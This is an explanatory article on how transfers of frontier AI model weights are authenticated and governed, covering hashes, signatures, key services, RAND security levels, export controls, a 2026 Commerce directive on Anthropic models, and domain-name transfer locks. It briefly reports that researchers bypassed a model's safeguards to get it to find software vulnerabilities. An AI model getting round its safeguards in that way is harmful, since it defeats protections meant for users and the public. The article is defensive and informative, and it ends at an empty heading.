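# Authenticating transfers of frontier AI model weights

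## What it means for model weights to change hands

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly keep these files secret, but they also have to move them, for instance to a cloud company's data centres to serve customers, or to a government's own machines. Authenticating such a transfer means establishing, before a usable copy leaves, that the people entitled to approve the transfer did so and that the copy is going to the recipient they intended.

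Most of the techniques for authenticating transfers come from ordinary computer security. Weights are a harder case in one respect, because a model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, and a copy that reaches the wrong party can't be recalled. Developers publish little about how they move weights, so public knowledge comes mostly from proposed standards and a few announcements.

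### Weights and their copies

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who study AI companies' security, told SecurityWeek that "model weights" is a casual term for all of a model's trainable parameters. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) called the weights "massive matrices", which are very large tables of numbers.

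The size of the files follows from how many parameters there are and how precisely the developer stores each one. A common choice is a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A model with one trillion parameters then fills

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

At 1 byte per parameter, a less precise format that some operators use to save memory, the same model would fill 1 TB. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND described frontier models as terabytes in size and expected them to grow. RAND argued that this size helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It probably helps only a little once an attacker can reach the machines in person, since a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket.

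Suppose a company, Developer A, has trained a model of this size and wants a cloud company, Host B, to run it for paying customers. Developer A has to send Host B a checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the weights, which it has split into 400 files of 5 GB each.

When Developer A sends those files, Host B's machines write the same bytes to their own disks, and Developer A's files stay where they were. Nothing in the bytes marks either copy as the original. A domain name, by contrast, has one registered holder at a time. Transferring weights adds a holder, and the earlier holder still has them until its files are separately deleted, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

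For the same reason, nobody can undo a leak. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Someone who obtains a model's weights needs little else to use it. RAND named two other requirements. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which the holder might be able to infer from the weights. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, but they show that running a model costs far less than training one, which makes a stolen copy valuable.

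A holder can also change the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warns that organisations with the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards no longer apply to everyone. The guidance is about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, but the warning applies equally to a secret model obtained without authorisation, because it depends only on having the files.

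### Custody, ownership and access

Custody of weights means holding a copy of the files and the means to decrypt them. It differs from ownership, which is about legal rights, and from access through an interface, where a customer sends text to someone else's server and gets text back.

Custody, ownership and access often belong to different parties. Once Host B has the checkpoint and can decrypt it, it has custody of a model that Developer A still owns. Host B's customers have only access, since the weights never reach their computers. A thief has custody without any right to it. A storage company that keeps an encrypted backup but has no key has neither custody nor ownership. An investor who buys all of Developer A owns the company that owns the model, but may never use a machine that holds it.

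For security purposes, a transfer is an act that gives a new party custody of the weights or puts them in a new place. This includes copying the checkpoint to a second building of the same company, but not signing up a new customer for an online service.

### The usual transfers

RAND listed five environments in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public interface, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. Only on-premises deployment involves another organisation by definition, but a public interface often does too, because the developer rents the machines behind it. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as providers of the computing environments in which models run, for the US military among others. Renting machines,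 as Developer A does from Host B, is probably the most common way for a second company to gain custody of weights.

Moves between a developer's own data centres leave even less public trace, but each one still creates a copy that somebody has to guard. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move them back into data centres. Even for a fairly basic level of security, RAND recommends regulating and monitoring copies of the weights across the organisation's network.

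Some customers want the model on hardware they control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that AI companies face such requests for increasingly valuable models, including from "sovereign clouds", which keep data and machines within one country's legal borders. According to the article, a developer has no technical way to enforce the contract once the weights have left its data centre. A product launch by OPAQUE, a company that sells a remedy, prompted the article, so its description of the problem may be biased. The point still holds, because a contract lets Developer A sue after a breach but can't prevent someone from copying the weights.

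The best-documented transfer to a government network was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer there. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the model as "o1 or another o-series model" and says that Microsoft would take part in the work and that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. Venado then moved to a classified network, and by 28 August 2025 it was running OpenAI's o3 on its own NVIDIA chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Running o3 on those chips requires having its weights on the machine, so a usable copy must have reached the laboratory.

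The US Department of War has since widened the practice. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department signed agreements with OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection and Microsoft covering Impact Levels 6 and 7, two categories of classified network. Not all of these agreements involve transferring secret weights. Some of the companies provide cloud services, NVIDIA's part centres on models that are already open, and Reflection had not yet released a model when TechSpot wrote about the deals.

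TechSpot also reports that Anthropic's Claude models were among the few available in classified settings, largely through a platform run by the software company Palantir, until a contract dispute led the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When a relationship ends like that, someone has to deal with any copy of the model that the developer cannot reach.

An acquisition is unusual because it may not involve moving any data. If a larger company buys Developer A, the checkpoint can stay on the same disks in the same building. Custody changes when the buyer's staff receive the passwords and keys, which may happen weeks before or after the sale closes.

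### What a transfer procedure has to settle

Whatever the type of transfer, Developer A needs answers to the same questions before the checkpoint goes to Host B:

- Who is asking? A message from Developer A's head of infrastructure may come from an intruder who has taken over her account.
- Who consented? The person who asks may be entirely genuine and still lack the authority to approve the move alone.
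- Who will receive the weights? Host B is a company with many buildings and a great many machines, and Developer A may have agreed to only a few of them.
- Which files? Developer A probably keeps many checkpoints, some of them from before any safety training. The Los Alamos agreement named a family of models, and the one that arrived was o3. A contract can leave that open, but whoever sends the files cannot.
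- What happens to the old copy? If Developer A is leaving another host for Host B, the earlier host can go on running the model until someone deletes its files or destroys every copy of the key.

Verifying one part of a transfer does not verify the others. Authorised staff can still send the wrong checkpoint, or send the right one to the wrong building.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the first letter changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If Developer A and Host B each compute the hash of a 5 GB file and get the same result, they can be confident that their files are identical.

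A hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, because an attacker who replaces the file in transit can also replace the hash sent with it. Public-key signatures solve this problem. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one given to everybody. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

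RSA signatures show how this works, here with very small numbers. Developer A publishes the pair (33, 3) and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a hash of 4, it raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Host B raises 16 to the published power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had swapped in a file whose hash was 5, the check would have failed. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor with existing computers.

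Instead of signing all 2 TB, Developer A can list its 400 files with the hash of each and sign that list, which security engineers call a manifest. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signatures for much the same purpose, so that whoever receives a published model can confirm that it matches the original. They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, so a thief who has the key can produce signatures as valid as Developer A's.

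Encryption keeps data secret by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. For large files, the usual methods use the same key to scramble and unscramble. Encryption at rest protects data on a disk, so if a technician at Developer A steals a drive and sells it, the buyer gets meaningless bytes. Encryption in transit protects data on a network, so someone who taps the cable between Developer A and Host B learns very little beyond how much data was sent. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because Host B's chips must work with the actual numbers, which normally sit unscrambled in memory. Confidential computing, a form of hardware isolation, is meant to protect the weights during use.

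An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, while the files it protects run to 2 TB. Developer A can therefore send the encrypted files days in advance and release the key later. Host B gains custody only when it receives the key, so much of the effort in a careful transfer goes into deciding when to release it.

A key service stores decryption keys, checks the identity of each requester, and logs every request. When one of Host B's servers starts up, it might request the key to the checkpoint from Developer A's key service. The service compares the server's identity with a list of approved machines and either sends the key or refuses. If it refuses, the server is left with 2 TB of data it cannot decrypt. But if the server received the key yesterday and its operator kept a copy, the operator can still decrypt the checkpoint after the service refuses today's request.

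A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and computes with them internally, so the keys never have to leave it. If Developer A keeps its signing key in one, an employee can submit a manifest and get a signature back, but cannot copy the key. The employee can still submit a manifest that nobody approved, so preventing misuse of the key takes other controls.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

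The protection needed depends on who is trying to get the weights. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts, defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some measures in RAND's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Best-effort encryption of weights, access logs |
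| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, no back-up route for recovering keys |

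The levels are cumulative, and RAND offered them as a rough tool for calibration rather than a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. In 2024, RAND believed SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, so a developer at that level is in effect trusting everyone who can start copying the weights.

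RAND wrote its security levels for a single organisation's systems, but a transfer involves two organisations. RAND warned that attackers can steal the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere. If Developer A works at SL3 and Host B at SL2, the model has roughly SL2 protection after the transfer, regardless of what Developer A's own auditors find.

Outsiders can mostly only guess which security levels developers have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. The estimate was her own and based on no public figures. In August 2026, RAND published more detailed guidance for the middle of the scale. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls and is meant to be feasible within six to twelve months.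 RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

SL5, the top of the scale, has its own task force, led by Thiergart and Philip Reiner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project within that non-profit, with participants from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and the national security world. According to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group dates from March 2025 and wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Reiner, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and a colleague listed only as Guy wrote the draft standard.

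The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard is an overlay on NIST's catalogue, so it lists only additions and changes to the existing controls. Its 43 controls are not comparable with the 262 in RAND's SL3 guidance, because the Task Force deliberately began with work that takes years to prepare, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. The Task Force acknowledges that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. It also expects to refine the standard significantly as developers and governments respond. It updated the text on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number, and no later version appears to have followed.

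## Who may lawfully hold and transfer frontier weights

Developer A's systems check an approval against a list of people who may give one. The check can show that the head of infrastructure signed the manifest and that her name is on the list, but not that she belongs there or that the company was allowed to send the weights to Host B. The authority to approve or make a transfer comes from the owner's policy, its contracts and the law, not from authentication.

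As the owner, Developer A decides which of its staff may approve a transfer, and for which models. Its contracts can limit where the weights may go. The agreement with Host B may allow only two named data centres, and an older agreement with an investor may restrict where the model can run. The law can override the owner's decisions and its contracts, by forbidding a transfer that everyone involved wants or by ordering one that the owner opposes.

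### US export terms

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. In the examples below, Developer A is in California and Host B has a data centre in Norway.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
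| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | Developer A sends the checkpoint to Norway |
| Reexport | Sending it on from one foreign country to another | Host B copies the checkpoint from Norway to Japan |
| Transfer (in-country) | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | Host B gives its copy to another Norwegian company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A Brazilian engineer on a work visa opens the files in California |

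A copy sent between two buildings in Texas is a transfer for security purposes, but it is not a "transfer (in-country)", which is the export regulations' term for a transfer within a foreign country. It may still involve a deemed export if a foreign engineer can read the files at the destination. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat such a release as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to US citizens and permanent residents, who are not foreign persons.

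Under the regulations, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender uses end-to-end encryption that meets an accepted standard and nobody deliberately stores the files in certain countries, including China and Russia. Handing over the decryption key, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same permission as exporting the technology. If Developer A sends encrypted files on Monday and the key on Friday, it should have any permission it needs by Friday at the latest.

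### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

BIS first put a control on weights themselves in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created a category, numbered 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the additions and multiplications performed in training, and it included any later fine-tuning. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Developer A's model has 10^12 parameters, so it would reach the threshold at

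10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and those would need more data to get there.

A developer needed a licence to export such weights to any country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications for destinations outside a list of favoured countries. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model. BIS did not believe that any model met the criteria at the time, but expected that some soon would.

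Companies headquartered in the listed countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they were not located in places such as China and kept the weights in a facility that met specified security guidelines. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips. BIS warned cloud companies that a foreign customer training such a model might be about to export it, and told them to ask whether the customer planned to do so.

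The rule is no longer in force. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and some accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat that announcement as the rescission. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a BIS rule formally repealed it and removed the 4E091 control, effective 19 November 2026. Since then, no US rule has required a licence for closed weights solely because of how much computation went into them. Other parts of the regulations still apply, including restrictions on military-intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries, which Commerce relied on in June 2026.

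### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, an "individually-validated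 license prior to the export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

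Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics about this risk, and that the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

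Commerce partly lifted the order two weeks later. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of entities "at any time".

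An annex of this kind is a legal list of approved recipients, like the one a key service might hold, except that a minister can rewrite it overnight. For those few days, the licence requirement for the listed entities did not cover Mythos 5 but still covered Fable 5, although the two shared an underlying model. If their weight files were also identical, a hash could not have distinguished a permitted transfer from a forbidden one.

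On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's public statement that exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including deemed exports and reexports, no longer needed a licence. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Since the licence requirement had ended, this limit came from how Anthropic was releasing the model in coordination with the government.

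The withdrawal is conditional. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks those commitments, but it has not defined what would count as either. Developers can't look up the criteria, because the matter was handled in private letters and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. No later letter reimposing the controls appears to be public.

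### Whether access is an export

Commerce's order covered people who would only have typed questions into a website, while the weights stayed on machines that Anthropic or its cloud hosts controlled. Whether such access counts as an export is legally contested.

The case against Commerce rests largely on the department's own past advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the underlying technology, so potential access alone is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or architecture. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the machine-readable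 form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Congress's recent actions suggest that BIS lacks the authority to regulate remote access to controlled items. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that authority (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). When Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a Senate version, Senator McCormick's office said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

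Commerce has not published a full legal argument, so others have tried to construct one. Harvard Law Review suggests that the department would point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If enough access lets a rival reproduce much of the model, using it becomes harder to distinguish from receiving it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. That argument would avoid the question of whether the user has received anything, but Lutnick's letter named the models and not their outputs.

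The department has since taken a broader view of remote access to chips. Its November 2026 rule restricts the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to BIS's earlier guidance on cloud computing, and notes that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act. The rule concerns chips rather than models, so it doesn't settle the question about Fable 5, but it suggests Commerce won't readily return to its old position.

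The directive also drew procedural objections. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controls on emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for a letter like Commerce's. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on its legality.

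On present evidence, the critics have the stronger reading of the existing rules, but their argument does little to help Developer A because it depends on the weights staying where they are. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". Some doubt remains because the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify one. A developer would be unwise to rely on that doubt when sending a frontier checkpoint abroad.

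### State law and the EU code

Export law governs where weights may go, while a newer group of rules governs how developers guard them. One of these, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the abandoned federal rule. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers an employee who sends a checkpoint without permission as well as an outside thief. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular control, so Developer A could satisfy this requirement with a weak procedure that it describes accurately.

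California's duty to report stolen weights is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developer A may therefore never have to report a theft under this provision if the thief quietly runs the stolen checkpoint.

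New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of that text with definitions close to California's.

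The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes into more detail about storage. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks signatories to keep a secure internal registry of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights, to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and to prevent unauthorised copying to devices that they don't manage. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if the breach has hurt nobody. Developer A may therefore have promised to tell the EU about a theft that it doesn't legally have to report to California's emergency office.

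Under these texts, developers choose their own controls but are accountable for describing them accurately, following them and reporting certain failures. None of the texts requires an authorization code, approval by two people or a signed receipt.

### Orders to hand over weights

A government can also require a transfer. In the United States, a court can order a company to produce files in a lawsuit, or issue a search warrant in a criminal investigation. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has long let presidents allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence and require companies to put government orders first. It is unclear whether that wording covers a demand for model weights.

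The closest the US government is publicly known to have come to demanding a developer's model weights was in its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the dispute as being about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the Department of War had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. The department instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. The threat concerned the terms on which the department could use the model, and no demand for the weights themselves appears to have become public.

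Governments can often get what they want without taking custody of the weights. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents about a general-purpose model and carry out its own evaluations. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic ten days later made the scheme voluntary in name only. Kessler gave that view some support when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A company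 under such pressure may agree to a transfer without a formal demand.

A transfer made under a valid order passes every authentication check because the right people approve it. Suppose a court orders Developer A to deliver its checkpoint to a government laboratory. Its lawyers confirm that the order is binding, the usual approvers sign, and the laboratory proves its identity. The hashes match and the key service releases the key. The logs then look exactly like those of a voluntary transfer, because cryptography can establish who consented but not whether they were free to refuse.

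Authentication can help with forged orders. Developer A's lawyers can call the court or agency on a number they found themselves and compare the document with the official record. They should be especially careful if the order demands secrecy and a reply within the hour, although a real order can also arrive late on a Friday with very little time to comply, as the June directive did.

A government with power over Host B could also serve it with an order. If Host B holds both the files and the key, the government may not need Developer A's cooperation, and it may forbid Host B to mention the demand. Developer A can ask for a contract term that requires Host B to give notice wherever the law allows it. To limit what Host B could be ordered to hand over, Developer A would have to keep the key out of Host B's reach.

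### What Developer A must settle before seeking approval

People who approve a transfer are poorly placed to research export law while a request is waiting on their screens. Developer A's lawyers need to have established the following facts beforehand and recorded them with the request:

- **The owner and its representatives.** Developer A needs to know that it owns the checkpoint outright, that no earlier contract restricts where the model may run, and which of its officers can bind the company.
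- **The recipient in law.** "Host B" may be a group of companies in several countries. The contract should name the one that will hold the weights, its ultimate parent and the permitted buildings.
- **The countries involved.** These include the place where Host B will receive the key and any country to which it may later copy the files, since a reexport may need a permission of its own.
- **The people who could read the weights.** After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Checking a few dozen engineers at Host B is far easier than checking millions of customers, but Developer A has to do it before the key leaves.
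- **Any private order about this model.** Host B can't find an "is informed" letter in a public register. Spencer Fane recommends that customers make AI suppliers state in the contract whether one is pending or threatened, and promise to tell them if one arrives.
- **Reporting duties.** If the copy at Host B leaks, Developer A may have five days to report it under the EU code, so the contract has to oblige Host B to tell it sooner than that.
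- **An expiry date for the legal clearance.** Lutnick could change his list of approved entities at any time. A clearance from the day when the first encrypted file left may be out of date when Host B asks for the key, and Developer A should check it again before releasing it.

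## Authorization codes and transfer locks

Once Developer A's lawyers have cleared a transfer, its systems have to recognise that transfer and refuse all others. For about twenty years, internet domain names have had an authorization code that the holder must provide and a lock that blocks every transfer until someone removes it. Domain names differ from weights in ways that limit how much Developer A can borrow, but their long use of codes and locks shows where these tend to fail.

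### How a domain name changes registrar

A company that wants a web address buys it from a registrar, which manages the name on the company's behalf. A registry keeps the master database for all names with the same ending, such as .com, and records which registrar manages each one. The rules for moving a name between registrars come from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. All registrars have had to follow the current version of ICANN's *Transfer Policy* (2024) since August 2025. If Developer A wants to move its own web address to a new registrar, the steps are roughly these:

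1. Developer A removes the lock, a status in the registry's database called "clientTransferProhibited". If customers can't do this themselves, the old registrar has five days to do it for them.
2. Developer A gets the authorization code for that name from the old registrar, which again has up to five days.
3. Developer A gives the code to the new registrar, which sends it to the registry with a transfer command. The registry checks the code and notifies both registrars.
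4. The old registrar tells Developer A about the request within 24 hours.
5. The registry waits up to five days for an objection from the old registrar. If none comes, it records the new registrar in its database.

ICANN notes that registrars must also identify themselves to the registry with digital certificates, a user ID and a password. A thief with a stolen code can get around this by becoming a customer of any registrar.

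If Developer A doesn't respond to the notice, the policy requires the old registrar to let the transfer proceed unless it has one of a few permitted reasons to refuse. The policy also forbids registrars from making it harder to remove the lock or get the code than to change the holder's contact details. ICANN wants customers to be able to leave, and a registrar about to lose one has a motive to stall. But the second rule means that an intruder who can edit the contact details can usually also remove the lock and get the code.

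Officially, the authorization code only identifies the domain name's holder, and a separate form gives consent to the transfer. The new registrar is supposed to collect that form, but ICANN's board suspended enforcement of this requirement in January 2020. In practice, anyone with the code for an unlocked name can transfer it unless somebody objects in time.

The current policy sets no expiry date for codes, so one in an old email may still work years later. ICANN's GNSO, which develops policy for domain endings such as .com, proposed stricter rules in its *Final Report on the Transfer Policy Review Policy Development Process* (2025). Registrars would create a code only when the domain holder asks for one. Each code would have at least 128 bits of randomness, work only once and expire after 14 days. The registrar would have to notify the holder within 10 minutes of issuing the code and explain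 how to cancel it.

The registry would enforce the expiry, because a registrar's computers might be down when a code is due to expire. The registry would also store codes securely. RFC 9154, the standard that the GNSO cites, recommends keeping only a hash of each code, computed with random data, so that a thief who copies the database doesn't learn the codes.

An attacker has practically no chance of guessing such a code. There are 2^128 possibilities, about 3.4 × 10^38, and an attacker making a million guesses a second for the full 14 days would try only 1.2 × 10^12 of them. The realistic danger is that someone steals the code or tricks its holder into handing it over. The GNSO's measures shorten the time in which a stolen code works, but anyone who has the code during that time can still use it.

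These rules are not yet in force. After ICANN's June 2026 meeting, the *ICANN86 Policy Recap* from OpenSRS, which supplies domain names to resellers, reported that the board had adopted the recommendations, but a team still had to turn them into policy text.

The registry can set a stronger lock on valuable domain names, with the status "serverTransferProhibited". 10corp, which publishes guidance on transfers, lists this status among the reasons a registrar may refuse a transfer. Nobody can remove the lock through the ordinary registrar account. Verisign, the registry for .com, sells this service through registrars and checks by phone with a named person at the registrar before unlocking a name. An intruder who has taken over the customer's account must therefore also deceive someone at a second organisation.

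### The theft of perl.com

In January 2021, the owner of perl.com, a website about the Perl programming language, lost control of the domain name for about a week. In *The Hijacking of Perl.com* (2021), the site's editor, brian d foy, wrote that he believed someone had deceived the registrar, Network Solutions, with false documents around September 2020, though he had no confirmation from the company. The name moved to a second registrar in December and a third in January. Nobody noticed the earlier steps because the thief left the website running until January.

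If foy is right, the registrar accepted an impostor as the customer, which let the impostor use the code and the lock as the real owner would, without either failing technically. A lock at the registry might have helped by involving a second organisation. Waiting periods did little, because the policy allows a registrar to refuse a transfer within 60 days of the previous one but doesn't require it to, and a thief can wait out any fixed delay if nobody is monitoring for theft in the meantime.

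The owner got the name back because the registry could correct its database. ICANN's policy provides for this by requiring registrars to keep an emergency contact who answers other registrars within four hours, and by requiring a registry to reverse a transfer within five days if both registrars agree that it was improper or a court orders it. Treating silence as consent is reasonable when mistaken transfers can be reversed.

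### What a lock on weights has to act on

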